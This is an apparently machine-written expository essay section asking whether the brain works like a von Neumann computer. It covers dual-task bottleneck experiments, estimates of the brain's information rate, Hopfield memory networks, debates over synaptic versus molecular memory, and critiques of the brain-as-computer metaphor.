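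Suppose that in both tasks perception takes 100 milliseconds, the decision 150 and the movement 100, so that either task alone takes 350. If the second stimulus appears 50 milliseconds after the first, its perception ends at 150, counting from the first stimulus. The first decision doesn't end until 250, so the second decision has to wait 100 milliseconds, and RT2 is 250 + 150 + 100 − 50 = 450. With a gap of 300, perception of the second stimulus ends at 400, after the first decision is over, and RT2 is 400 + 150 + 100 − 300 = 350. The delay disappears once the gap reaches 150. Below that, each millisecond taken off the gap adds one to RT2.

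The waiting time allows a more demanding test. If the second stimulus is harder to perceive, so that A2 rises from 100 to 150, RT2 rises to 400 at the long gap but stays at 450 at the short gap, because the extra perception happens while the second task would be waiting anyway. If instead the second decision is harder and B2 rises by 50, RT2 rises by 50 at both gaps. Experimenters can therefore tell from RT2 alone which stage a difficulty affects.

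Sigman and Dehaene (2005), in *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, used this logic. Participants decided whether a number was larger or smaller than 45 and whether a tone was high or low. The experimenters made the number task harder by spelling the number out as a word, choosing a number close to 45, or asking for two taps instead of one. The results fitted the idea that spelling affects perception, closeness affects the central decision, and the extra tap affects movement.

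These difficulties also affected the spread of response times differently. When people did the number task alone, the extra tap added about 250 milliseconds to the average response but hardly changed the spread. A number close to 45 added only about 40 milliseconds but made the times noticeably more variable. Sigman and Dehaene concluded that the central decision is a noisy accumulation of evidence that continues until the total reaches a threshold. On this account, most of the variation in response times arises in the serial stage, so a serial process need not be deterministic.

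### Timing the stages in the brain

In 2008 Sigman and Dehaene looked for the stages in brain activity. Dehaene (2026) still presented this experiment in his lectures at the Collège de France. A number (28, 37, 53 or 62) appeared for 150 milliseconds, and the right hand reported whether it was larger than 45. A high or low tone followed after 0, 300, 900 or 1,200 milliseconds, and the left hand reported its pitch. Twenty-one people did this while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The response to the number took about the same time at every gap, but the response to the tone did not:

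| Gap (ms) | Response to the tone, measured from the number (ms) | Response to the tone, measured from the tone (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 990 |
| 300 | 1,042 | 742 |
| 900 | 1,420 | 520 |
| 1,200 | 1,680 | 480 |

If people had always had to wait for the number task before responding to the tone, lengthening the gap from 0 to 300 milliseconds would have cut their response time, measured from the tone, by 300 milliseconds. It fell by about 250, probably because they sometimes finished the number task early enough that they didn't have to wait the full time.

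In the electrical recordings, an early wave of activity followed the tone at a fixed interval, even when the person was still busy with the number. Roughly the first 250 milliseconds of processing were not delayed. When the tone came soon after the number, a later, more widespread wave was delayed by about as much as the response to the tone. The early wave was somewhat weaker during the number task, so that task seems to have slightly affected hearing without delaying it.

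Sigman and Dehaene also scanned 16 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood. The auditory cortex responded to the tone without delay, while parts of the parietal and frontal cortex showed the delay. No region became more active overall when the tasks overlapped; the same work happened later, as one would expect if the tasks were queued.

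Ordinary fMRI is slow for this purpose, because it takes an image only every second or two. Yue, Newton and Marois (2025), in *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, took one every 199 milliseconds. Their 26 participants had to make one of eight eye movements in response to a sound and press one of eight buttons in response to a colour. The second response took 1,607 milliseconds at a gap of 300 but 1,072 at a gap of 1,500, while the first lost only about 32. Activity specific to each task ran one after the other in a network of frontal and parietal areas that takes part in many kinds of demanding task. Earlier, sensory processing ran largely in parallel. (The evidence for this comes mainly from hearing, because the eye movements themselves activated the visual cortex.)

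Brain recordings also suggest that the parallel and serial stages are less sharply divided than in Pashler's model. *Time-Resolved Decoding of Two Processing Chains during Dual-Task Interference* used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity, and found that processing for the two tasks could overlap for several hundred milliseconds. After about 500 milliseconds the tasks interfered with each other. Processes of the first task became shorter, and those of the second became longer or came later. The effect on the first task does not fit a simple queue, in which the second task should have no effect on the first.

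### A serial stage made of parallel parts

None of this explains why tasks should queue in a brain whose billions of neurons work at the same time. *The Brain's Router* (Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues, 2010) describes a simulated network of about 20,000 neurons and 46 million connections in which a queue arises. The network's central part, the router, connects groups of sensory neurons to groups that trigger responses.

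Each pairing of a stimulus with a response has its own group of router neurons. "Task-setting" neurons hold the rule for each task and excite only the router neurons that the rule needs. The router neurons then add up signals from the senses until their activity reaches a threshold and sets off a burst in the response neurons. The burst inhibits the neurons that have just done the task, so that another task can begin.

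The queue forms because the task-setting groups inhibit each other. While the rule for the first task is active, the router neurons for the second lack the excitation they need to add up their signals properly. The second stimulus still passes through the sensory layers, and loops of connections sustain the activity in the last of these. When the first response clears the router, the second rule becomes active and the router picks up the stored signal. The simulated response times showed the same pattern as people's, including a fall in RT2 of one millisecond for each millisecond added to a short gap.

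Like von Neumann's serial machines, the simulated network needs extra memory to hold what is waiting. Zylberberg and colleagues disturbed this memory by masking the second stimulus with another one immediately after it. When the first and second stimuli were 50 milliseconds apart, the network responded correctly to the second in only 49 per cent of trials, and in most of the others it did not respond to it at all. When they were 500 milliseconds apart, it responded correctly in 90 per cent. People have a similar difficulty, known as the attentional blink, in which they fail to notice a masked stimulus that comes soon after another one they had to attend to.

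Competition of this kind is useful when two rules conflict. If the word "red" is printed in green ink, the correct answer is "red" when the task is to read the word and "green" when the task is to name the colour, so only one rule should be active. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that the brain may also limit itself to one rule at a time when the tasks don't conflict. They also point out that a real brain could hardly keep a separate group of neurons for every possible pairing. It would have to represent each pairing by a pattern across shared neurons, and these patterns can get mixed up. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 together mean "tone to left hand" and neurons 3 and 4 mean "number to right hand", while 1 and 3 mean "tone to right hand" and 2 and 4 mean "number to left hand". If all four fire at once, nothing shows which hand should answer which stimulus, a problem the brain can avoid by using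 one pattern at a time.

The modellers built the competition into their simulation, along with a circuit that fixed the order of the tasks. The simulation shows that inhibition is enough to make parallel neurons behave serially, but it can't show that the brain uses inhibition to do this.

### Strategy, practice and the bottleneck

Some psychologists doubt that a fixed bottleneck exists. David Meyer and David Kieras argued in 1997 that people can make two decisions at once but usually adopt a strategy of finishing one task first. Experimenters often encourage this by telling them which response to give first. In 2001 Schumacher and colleagues reported that the interference between two tasks could almost disappear with enough practice, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent limit.

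In one reply to the strategy argument, experimenters at Vanderbilt University paid people to work in parallel. Participants pressed one of eight keys in response to a sound and said "Bah" or "Koe" in response to a coloured disc. Sometimes the sound came 300 milliseconds before the disc, but they always had to answer the disc first. If they could work on both decisions at once, they should start on the sound immediately and take no longer to press the key after the sound than when both stimuli came together. Otherwise, they would have to leave the sound until after the disc and would take about 300 milliseconds longer. The experimenters explained this with a diagram, told participants not to wait for the disc, and paid them a 7.8-cent bonus each time they pressed the right key before a deadline.

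The 12 participants still pressed the key 208 milliseconds later when the sound came first, and made more mistakes. A tight deadline may have rushed them, so the experimenters tried a longer one with eight other people. Accuracy was now the same in both conditions, and the key press came 288 milliseconds later, close to the 300 expected if the tasks queue. These groups are small, but people usually try to change a strategy they know is losing them money. The participants had only a moderate amount of practice, so the experiment does not show what long practice can do.

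Pashler's model can account for much of the effect of practice. If practice cuts each decision in the earlier example from 150 to 50 milliseconds, a task alone takes 250. At a gap of 50, the first decision ends at 150, exactly when perception of the second stimulus ends, and RT2 is 150 + 50 + 100 − 50 = 250. The second response is no longer delayed, although the two decisions still happen one after the other. At a gap of 0, the delay would be only 50 milliseconds. Practice may also let a task bypass the central decision, particularly when the stimulus and response are naturally paired, as in repeating a word one has just heard. If two such tasks run smoothly together, we learn little about the bottleneck, since at most one of them may be using it.

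Another theory holds that the central stage has a limited capacity that two tasks can share, with each running more slowly. *Parallel and serial task processing in the PRP paradigm* describes work by Lehle and Hübner, who asked people to respond to a target while treating the items beside it as a second task. People showed more interference when told to work on both tasks at once than when told to take them in turn. In a follow-up, heart rate and the skin's electrical activity suggested that people made more effort when they worked serially. So people can adjust how much they let two tasks overlap, which they couldn't do if the central stage always handled one task at a time. But the items were side by side, so part of the interference might have come from perceiving them together, before any central decision.

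Sharing should also slow the first response, but the first response did not slow in the 2008 experiment. It did slow in an earlier experiment, reported in *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck* (Sigman and Dehaene, 2006), where people could not predict which stimulus would come first. When the tone came first and people answered it first, they took about 1,142 milliseconds to respond if the gap between the stimuli was under 300 milliseconds, and about 964 if it was longer. Sigman and Dehaene attributed this to choosing a task and preparing for it, not to sharing. Even when both stimuli appeared together, the two responses came within 150 milliseconds of each other in only 0.8 per cent of trials.

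For unfamiliar tasks with arbitrary rules, then, the evidence favours a bottleneck over a chosen strategy of handling the tasks in turn. The evidence that practice could never remove this limit is much weaker. It would also be hard to distinguish a queue, in which one task waits for the other, from a shared capacity that one task uses almost entirely.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister studied this limit in another way in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024; published in *Neuron* in 2025). They estimated how many bits of information people can turn into behaviour each second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so choosing among eight equally likely options takes three bits.

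One of their estimates concerns an advanced typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. A random choice among 26 letters would be worth 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one. Therefore:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

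Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random characters. The estimate excludes how hard the typist strikes each key, because this doesn't affect the text.

The limit might be in the fingers, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. The cube's position holds about 65 bits of information, and one record holder memorised it in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* explains that the estimates come from existing studies and records, not new experiments. They range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so ten bits per second is only a rough figure.

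The senses can take in far more. One cone, a light-sensitive cell for colour vision, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has about 6 million of them, which gives 1.6 × 10⁹ bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to 10⁹, a hundred million times the rate of behaviour. The optic nerve carries at most about 10⁸ bits per second, so the retina removes over nine-tenths of the signal before it leaves the eye.

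Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the estimate for behaviour leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he told Zimmer (2024) of the New York Times, although he found the argument about conscious tasks convincing. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in high data rates, estimated that recording posture alone would take about 465 bits per second. This assumes 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, recorded 10 times a second (14 × 3.32 × 10 ≈ 465).

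That figure is probably much too high for the same reason that 4.7 bits is too high for a letter of English. It treats every position of every joint as equally likely, regardless of what the other joints are doing or where the joint was a tenth of a second earlier. But Sauerbrei's basic point holds even if the number is smaller. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It proposes that ten bits per second measures how fast a person can settle the outcome of a task, while much of the complexity of behaviour lies in the body, in lower-level neural control and in feedback from the senses. The comparison with 10⁹ is also somewhat lopsided, because it counts every difference a cone can signal but only the differences in behaviour that matter to the task.

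A serial bottleneck would help to explain the low rate. In the tasks that Yue and colleagues used, each response carried three bits and took about a second. Zheng and Meister link the low rate to serial thought, and add that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Herbert Simon built his theory of problem solving on this kind of seriality. Still, a low rate doesn't prove that a system is serial. Twelve jurors can all think at once for a whole day and produce a one-bit verdict. And parallel thought wouldn't close the gap between thought and the senses. Meister told Scientific American that a thousand simultaneous thoughts would make the discrepancy smaller, but by his own figures the senses would still take in information a hundred thousand times faster.

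### The likeness to a serial processor

The central stage resembles the processor of a von Neumann machine in that tasks have to take turns using it, and their inputs wait in a store until it is free. It is also flexible. After a few words of instruction, the same frontal and parietal areas can connect a tone to the left hand in one experiment and a colour to a finger in another, much as one adder performs every addition in a program.

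Processing within this stage is parallel, though, because the hundred-step rule applies here too. A 300-millisecond decision has time for only about 60 neural steps. Even models of the mind that are serial by design divide such a decision into smaller steps. ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, carries out if-then rules one at a time, at about 50 milliseconds each, and Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that one pass through the bottleneck corresponds to a sequence of these rules.

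The brain and a von Neumann machine may also have different reasons for doing tasks in turn. A von Neumann machine has only one arithmetic unit. In the router model, the brain has enough neurons for both tasks, but the tasks take turns because the active rule suppresses the other. With practice, a person may be able to do a task without it having to wait for another, whereas a program that has added the same two numbers a million times still has to send them through the adder.

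## Whether the brain has a stored program and addressable memory

When two tasks overlap, a person has to hold the second stimulus and the rule for responding to it in memory until the central stage is free. A von Neumann machine would keep both in numbered locations of a single memory. Nobody has found such locations in the brain, but people do remember things and follow instructions, so the brain must either do this some other way or have an equivalent that nobody has recognised.

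Von Neumann called the use of numbered locations direct addressing, and every computer of his day relied on it. An address can be unrelated to what is stored there. The imaginary machine described earlier gets the number 6 by reading address 20. To find a number between 5 and 8 without an address, the program would have to search the locations until it found one. People usually remember something from part of its content. A few notes bring back a song, without the person having to know where in the brain it is stored.

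### Von Neumann's search for the brain's memory

Von Neumann was sure that the nervous system had a memory, because he couldn't see how so complicated an automaton could do without one. He admitted that he had no idea where it was, and compared his ignorance to that of the Greeks who suspected that the mind was in the diaphragm. He did try to estimate its size. He assumed that each neuron takes in about 14 bits per second, that there are 10¹⁰ neurons, and that a life lasts 60 years, or about 2 × 10⁹ seconds:

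14 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10⁹ = 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits

Computers of the time needed 10⁵ to 10⁶ bits. The estimate assumes that people never truly forget, because an impression stays in the nervous system for life even after it leaves the centre of attention. It also treats every neuron as a receptor for new information.

Both assumptions raise the figure. Most neurons get their input from other neurons, so the sum counts the same information many times. If the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, the figure would also require each one to store nearly 3 million bits. In 2015, Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues measured synapses in a small block of rat hippocampus and could distinguish about 26 sizes, enough for each synapse to store 4.7 bits. At that rate, 10¹⁴ synapses could hold about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. At Zheng and Meister's ten bits per second, 60 years of behaviour amounts to 2 × 10¹⁰ bits, so the synapses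 would have far more capacity than they needed even if people remembered everything they attended to.

Von Neumann listed several candidates for what the brain's memory is made of. Frequent use might lower a neuron's threshold or strengthen a connection. Genes are a kind of memory, and some chemical states in the body might also perpetuate themselves. He doubted that the brain relied mainly on activity circulating around loops of neurons, because this takes very many active parts to store little. The ENIAC had stored numbers in a similar way, in pairs of vacuum tubes, and its fast memory held only a few dozen numbers although the machine had 22,000 tubes. Later computers used quite different components for memory, and he thought the brain might too.

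### Memory in the strengths of synapses

When Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists for a 2025 paper, about 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on which neurons are connected and how strongly. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949 that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. Timothy Bliss and Terje Lømo found an effect of this kind in 1973. They sent short, rapid bursts of pulses along a pathway into the hippocampus of anaesthetised rabbits, and for hours afterwards a single pulse along the same pathway produced a larger response.

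A stronger synapse alone is not a retrievable memory. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield showed how a network could retrieve a memory from part of its content, which makes the network a content-addressable memory. In his example, the memory is a reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier, and someone who remembers only "Wannier, 1941" should be able to retrieve the full reference.

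A network of eight units is enough to show the method. Each unit is on (+1) or off (−1), and the network has to store two patterns, A and B. Every pair of units has a connection, whose weight starts at 0. For each stored pattern, the weight goes up by 1 if the two units are in the same state and down by 1 if they are in opposite states:

wᵢⱼ = AᵢAⱼ + BᵢBⱼ

Units 1 and 3 match in both patterns, so their weight is 2. Units 1 and 6 are opposite in both, which gives −2. Units 1 and 2 match in A but not in B, which gives 0. To recall a pattern, each unit multiplies the state of every other unit by the weight between them and adds up the results. It turns on if the total is positive and off if it is negative. Suppose the network starts from a copy of A in which unit 1 is wrong:

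| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pattern B | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Damaged copy of A | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total input | +6 | +6 | +2 | +6 | −6 | −2 | −6 | −2 |
| New state | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Unit 1 has non-zero connections only to units 3, 6 and 8, with weights of 2, −2 and −2. Its total is (2 × 1) + (−2 × −1) + (−2 × −1) = 6, so it turns on. The other units already have the right sign, so they stay as they are, and the network has recovered A. The same weights recover B from a copy with one wrong unit.

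Hopfield also showed why such a network settles down instead of changing for ever. He defined a quantity that he called energy, by analogy with physics:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

where sᵢ is the state of unit i and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different units. If the weights are the same in both directions and the units update one at a time, no change of state can raise E. Here it falls from −12 for the damaged copy to −24 for A, and from there no single change can lower it further.

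This network has no addresses and no processor separate from its memory. The same connections store and retrieve both patterns. Losing one connection does little harm. Without the one between units 1 and 3, for example, unit 1 still gets a total of 4 and turns on. But the network has faults that a numbered memory lacks. The opposite of A is also a stable state, although nobody stored it. Hopfield found that recall broke down once he stored more than about 15 patterns per 100 units, because each new pattern disturbs the old ones. Unlike the network's connections, real synapses needn't have the same strength in both directions.

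A serial computer can run a Hopfield network, just as it can imitate the carry unit, so ease of recall from fragments can't prove that the brain lacks addresses. It does show that the brain could work without them, at least for recognising and completing patterns. Arithmetic is harder to explain this way.

### The case for a memory that holds numbers

The psychologist Randy Gallistel and the mathematician Adam Philip King argued in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009) that animals need a read-write memory for quantities. One of their main examples was the desert ant, which wanders from its nest in search of food and then heads straight home. If an experimenter moves the ant before it heads home, it walks the direction and distance that would have taken it home from where it was picked up and then starts searching for the nest, so it must have been keeping track of its position.

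If the ant walks a distance d at an angle θ from east, the arithmetic is

new east = old east + d cos θ, new north = old north + d sin θ

An ant that walks 30 metres east and 40 metres north from its nest ends up √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres away. To keep track of its position, the ant has to retrieve its previous east and north distances, add the latest step and store the result, much as a computer updates a running total.

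Gallistel and King thought the ant's brain could not hold a ready-made answer for every case, because the possible cases multiply too fast. With 360 directions and 100 distances there are 36,000 possible positions, and a system that has to combine any two of them needs about 1.3 billion answers. A machine that can fetch two numbers and send them to an adder can use the same adder for every pair.

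Gallistel and King also doubted that a synapse could store such numbers. In theories of learning by association, the strength of a connection depends on how often two events have occurred together, how far apart they were and how large the reward was. One can't recover any of these from the strength alone, just as one can't recover two numbers from their sum. They suggested that neurons might store numbers in molecules inside the cell, which already copies and reads information in DNA. This idea is close to the self-perpetuating chemistry on von Neumann's list.

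Other researchers have since proposed a simpler mechanism for the ant's problem. Thomas Stone and colleagues (2017) built a model based on the anatomy of the bee brain, in which each of several groups of cells adds up the distance travelled in one direction. Other cells compare the totals with the insect's current heading and steer it home. The mechanism is more like a car's mileage counter, which adds to a stored number without using an address, than like a general memory. It still needs some way to hold the totals. Ioannis Pisokas and colleagues (2022) investigated how ants do this by letting them walk away from their nest and then cooling them until they were unconscious. When the ants revived, they set off in the right direction but had partly lost their memory of the distance. The researchers concluded that circulating neural activity could not store the totals and that a molecular process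 probably did.

So Gallistel and King may be right about molecules, even for a case that needs no addresses. The memory of birds that hide food is harder to explain with a few counters. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays hide worms, which they prefer, and peanuts, which keep longer. After 4 hours, the jays searched mostly where they had put the worms. After 124 hours, jays that had learned that worms go bad searched for the peanuts instead. A Hopfield network could link a place to a type of food, but the jay also has to work out how long ago it hid the food in each place.

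### A time interval in a single cell

The best-known experimental support for Gallistel's view comes from the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to time movements. If an animal repeatedly hears a tone and then gets a puff of air in the eye, it learns to blink just before the puff. Large neurons called Purkinje cells control this blink. They normally fire constantly and suppress the neurons that close the eye, so the eye closes when they pause. Signals about the tone reach a Purkinje cell through many thin parallel fibres, and signals about the puff reach it through one climbing fibre.

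On the usual account, the timing comes from the input. Different parallel fibres become active at different moments after the tone starts, and learning weakens the synapses of those active shortly before the puff. Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues (2014) tried to rule this out. They recorded from single Purkinje cells in ferrets whose higher brain they had disconnected. They replaced the tone with a steady train of electrical pulses applied directly to the parallel fibres, and the puff with stimulation of the climbing fibre. The climbing-fibre signal came between 150 and 300 milliseconds after the pulses started.

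After many pairings, the pulses alone made the cell pause. The pause was deepest around when the climbing-fibre signal used to arrive, and ended soon afterwards. Cells trained with a longer interval paused later. The timing persisted when the researchers used a drug to block inhibition from neighbouring neurons. A steady train of pulses carries no information about the interval, so the cell itself seems to have learned it. In 2015 the group found that blocking one type of receptor, mGluR7, largely removed the learned pause.

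This is good evidence that learning can involve more than making synapses stronger or weaker, but weaker evidence for a memory like a computer's. An hourglass with the right amount of sand runs for three minutes, but it doesn't store that interval as a number that an adder could use. The Purkinje cell may likewise have adjusted the speed of some chemical process. Earlier work in the same laboratory showed that such cells can unlearn a response and learn it again, so the store can change. However, no experiment has shown another part of the brain reading the interval and using it in a different calculation.

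Defenders of synaptic memory also point out that the electrode stimulated many parallel fibres, and that a Purkinje cell has well over 100,000 synapses with such fibres. If receptors at different synapses set off reactions of different speeds, training could select the synapses with the right delay. Others accept that a cell can keep time but doubt that it normally does so alone, because in an intact brain the input from the network varies over time and could supply part of the timing.

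### Recent work on memory traces

Neuroscientists can now look for the physical trace of a particular memory, called an engram. Sadegh Nabavi, Roberto Malinow and colleagues (2014) used light to activate a nerve pathway in rats and followed it with a shock, so that the rats learned to fear the stimulation. The rats stopped showing fear after a pattern of light pulses known to weaken the pathway's synapses, and the fear returned after a pattern known to strengthen them. This is among the most direct evidence so far that memory depends on the strength of synapses.

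Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues (2015) found a result that is harder to fit into the standard view. They marked the neurons that were active while mice learned to fear a certain cage, then gave the mice a drug that stops cells from making new protein. The marked cells' synapses did not strengthen as usual, and the mice no longer froze in the cage. But when the researchers activated the marked cells with light, the mice froze. The researchers thought the memory had survived in the pattern of which cells connect to which, even without the stronger synapses.

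However, a 2025 study by Marco Uytiepo, Anton Maximov and colleagues complicates that idea. They used an electron microscope to reconstruct part of the hippocampus of mice that had learned an association. Neurons that had been active during learning were not much more likely to connect to one another than to other neurons, contrary to what Hebb's rule would suggest. More of their outgoing terminals made contact with several neurons at once. The inside of the cells had also changed, including the mitochondria, which supply energy.

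None of these studies found anything like an address, and a cue was enough to bring back the memory in an untreated animal. They leave open how much of a memory is stored in the strength of synapses, how much in the wiring and how much inside the cell. Gallistel's hypothesis requires a large share to be inside the cell in a form that other processes can read, but there is still no evidence that they can read it.

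### Whether anyone programs a brain

A von Neumann machine also keeps its instructions in memory. In *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that seeing the brain as a biological computer is a mistake, since nobody engineered it or any other living thing. Natural selection has neither the knowledge nor the plan that an engineer uses to build something.

Brette applies this to programs in the book's fourth chapter. He writes in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* that calling the brain programmable means treating synaptic strengths as a program that someone or something can modify at will for a purpose. Evolution doesn't do this, because the genome specifies proteins and constrains how the brain develops but contains no map of the brain or list of synaptic strengths. Learning doesn't do it either, because synapses change only in the ways that certain biological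 processes allow, so a cat, for example, can't program itself to play chess.

Brette traces the mistake to the nets of McCulloch and Pitts, which can carry out any logical function if somebody chooses the right connections. The modeller therefore distinguishes variables, which change as the model runs, from parameters, which only the modeller changes. A review by 王 (2026), *大脑是不是一台计算机？* ("Is the brain a computer?"), compares parameters to a lamp's brightness knob, which the owner sets, and variables to the temperature of the bulb, which heats up by itself. The carry unit's threshold of 2 is a parameter, whereas synaptic strengths in a brain change without anyone setting them. Brette adds that a heap of transistors could also compute anything if someone wired it up correctly, but people don't call the heap a computer.

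The part of this argument about origins seems weaker than the rest. Since at least the 1990s, programmers have used random variation and selection to produce programs that nobody wrote. Brette could answer that somebody still chose what to select for, but whether a machine has a stored program depends on whether it reads and carries out stored instructions, not on who put them there. The evidence on that question supports Brette, since no one has found such instructions in the brain separate from the neurons that would carry them out.

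Brette's own test for being programmable weakens his case somewhat, because people seem to pass it. The test requires a way for a user to instruct a system to behave in a certain way. The people who pressed one key for a high tone and another for a low one had learned the rule from a few words of instruction. Kreiman, in *Neurons and Models*, lists "reprogrammable architecture" among the things he admires in brains, because the same piece of cortex can serve very different tasks. A cook can even treat instructions as data by memorising a recipe, noticing a mistake in the third step and correcting it before starting. Brette might reply that the cook has to understand the recipe and may refuse to follow it, whereas a processor does neither. That is a real difference, but people can still follow something like a stored program even if their neurons don't run on one. Von Neumann's short code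 is a fair comparison, because it is also a system of instructions that runs on top of another.

Artificial neural networks fall between brains and conventional computers. A procedure called gradient descent, rather than an engineer, sets the billions of weights in a language model. It repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the model's errors. The neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow told The Transmitter (2025) that the brain doesn't do gradient descent, though it may approximate it, and nobody can yet measure how it learns. 王 remarks that Brette has in mind the computer of 1958, with a program, a user and a numbered address for every memory cell, and that today's AI systems are losing those features. This is true of their behavior but not of their hardware, because each weight still has an address and an engineer can overwrite it at any time, while a surgeon can't do the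 same to a synapse.

### Whether the brain computes at all

The brain might compute without a program, as the carry unit does. Brette grants that the debate is usually about this weaker claim, and quotes David Marr, a founder of computational neuroscience, who thought it misleading to call the brain a computer without qualification but saw it as an information-processing device. Brette rejects that description too. According to 王, the philosopher Tim Crane wrote in the *Times Literary Supplement* that the book argues powerfully that there is no reason to think the brain is literally a computer. In *Nature*, Àlex Gómez-Marín praised the book for challenging entrenched theories that were holding the field back.

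The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who began her career building computational models of cells in the visual system, argues in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) that the brain is too complicated for anyone to know as it is, so scientists have to simplify. *Why the brain is not a computer* (Cooperrider, 2026) lists three of the strategies she discusses: analogy, mathematization and reductionism. Comparing the brain to a computer is an analogy of this kind. A model of a visual cell, for example, may treat it as a filter that adds up light and dark across a small patch of the scene. Such models work fairly well when an experimenter shows the animal bars and stripes, but less well for natural scenes. Chirimuuta objects to concluding from a model's usefulness that the cell really is a filter and its biology doesn't matter, but she doesn't think neuroscientists should therefore stop using such models.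 On Brain Inspired's *BI 244 Marco Facchin*, Facchin, also a philosopher, similarly distinguished using computational models from claiming that the mind and brain are computers.

Some defenders of neural computation think the disagreement is mostly about the word "computer". Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap (2022) pointed out that in computer science a computer is any physical system that could in principle compute whatever is computable. The brain qualifies, since a person with enough paper and time can follow any procedure that a Turing machine can. In everyday speech a computer is a manufactured device that works through its input step by step, and the brain obviously isn't one. The two sides misunderstand each other because they use different definitions, but agreeing on one wouldn't settle whether computation is a good explanation of what neurons do.

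Others want a stricter definition of computation. Middlebrooks notes in *Brain Inspired* that most neuroscientists use the word more or less casually for whatever the brain does. The neuroscientist Nima Dehghani is trying to specify when a physical system computes. The Transmitter's *What makes computation possible in brains?* (2026) describes one of his proposals, that small circuits that recur throughout the brain can produce new computations when they combine in the right way. A strict definition is riskier to defend because the brain might not meet it.

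Researchers still disagree about whether to call brain activity computational at all. Pitkow, the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa and the philosopher Luis Favela debated the question in The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2 December 2026). Favela had earlier joined Kelty-Stephen, Cisek and colleagues (2022) in looking for a metaphor to replace the computer. Critics often complain that no replacement has led to a comparable research programme. 王 makes the same complaint about Brette's account of the brain as living and self-organising, arguing that such a brain would have to be taken apart into something like a machine before anyone could study it.

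In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder thought that much of cognition might work like James Watt's governor for the steam engine. Two weighted arms spin with the engine and rise as it speeds up, which closes the steam valve. The arms and the engine act on each other continuously, so the governor regulates the engine without measuring its speed, subtracting the desired speed or calculating a correction. But the governor works only while it is connected to the engine. An ant that spends hours in a dark box still walks the right distance towards where its nest should be, and goes to the wrong place if someone has moved the ant. Something in the ant represented its position during those hours, and the ant had built up that representation by a rule that amounts to addition. On the weaker definition that is computation, whatever the ant's neurons are made of and however they came to be connected.

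### Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

One way to find out whether neuroscientists would have noticed addresses and a program in the brain is to try their methods on a machine whose design is fully known. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) did this with the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that powered the Apple I and, in a variant, the Atari games console. They simulated all of its roughly 3,500 transistors while the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*, and treated the three games as the chip's behaviour.

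Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, as a neurologist might study the effects of brain damage. Nearly half the transistors could be disabled with no effect, and disabling nearly half stopped all the games from starting. Some of the rest stopped only one game. A careless researcher could conclude that a transistor was specific to *Donkey Kong*, when it actually carries out a basic operation that this game happens to need and another doesn't. They also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of a spot on the screen, much as a visual neuron's does, although these transistors had no direct role in producing it. A statistical method that looks for common patterns in the activity picked out the chip's clock and the signal that controls reading from and writing to memory, but none of the results would have led anyone to the fetch-and-execute cycle.

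The comparison has limits. A transistor is far simpler than a neuron, a video game is a poor match for the simple tasks that experimenters give to animals, and brains often survive damage that would stop a chip. The games' instructions were also in a separate memory, and the 6502 had the same wiring for all three games, so no study of its transistors alone could have found the programs. When an animal learns, by contrast, the connections in its brain do change, and researchers have altered memories by changing them. Still, neuroscientists rely on many of the methods that failed to reveal the chip's design, so the failure of those methods to find a program in the brain is weaker evidence against one than it seems. Some of their successes are also weaker evidence than they seem, such as matching a brain area to a task because damage there disrupts the task. *A brain basis of dynamical intelligence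 for AI and computational neuroscience* (2021), a paper by computational neuroscientists, concedes that the field can't yet write down the equations behind the brain's algorithms.

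## Motive and emotion in problem solving: Simon's theory and the candle problem

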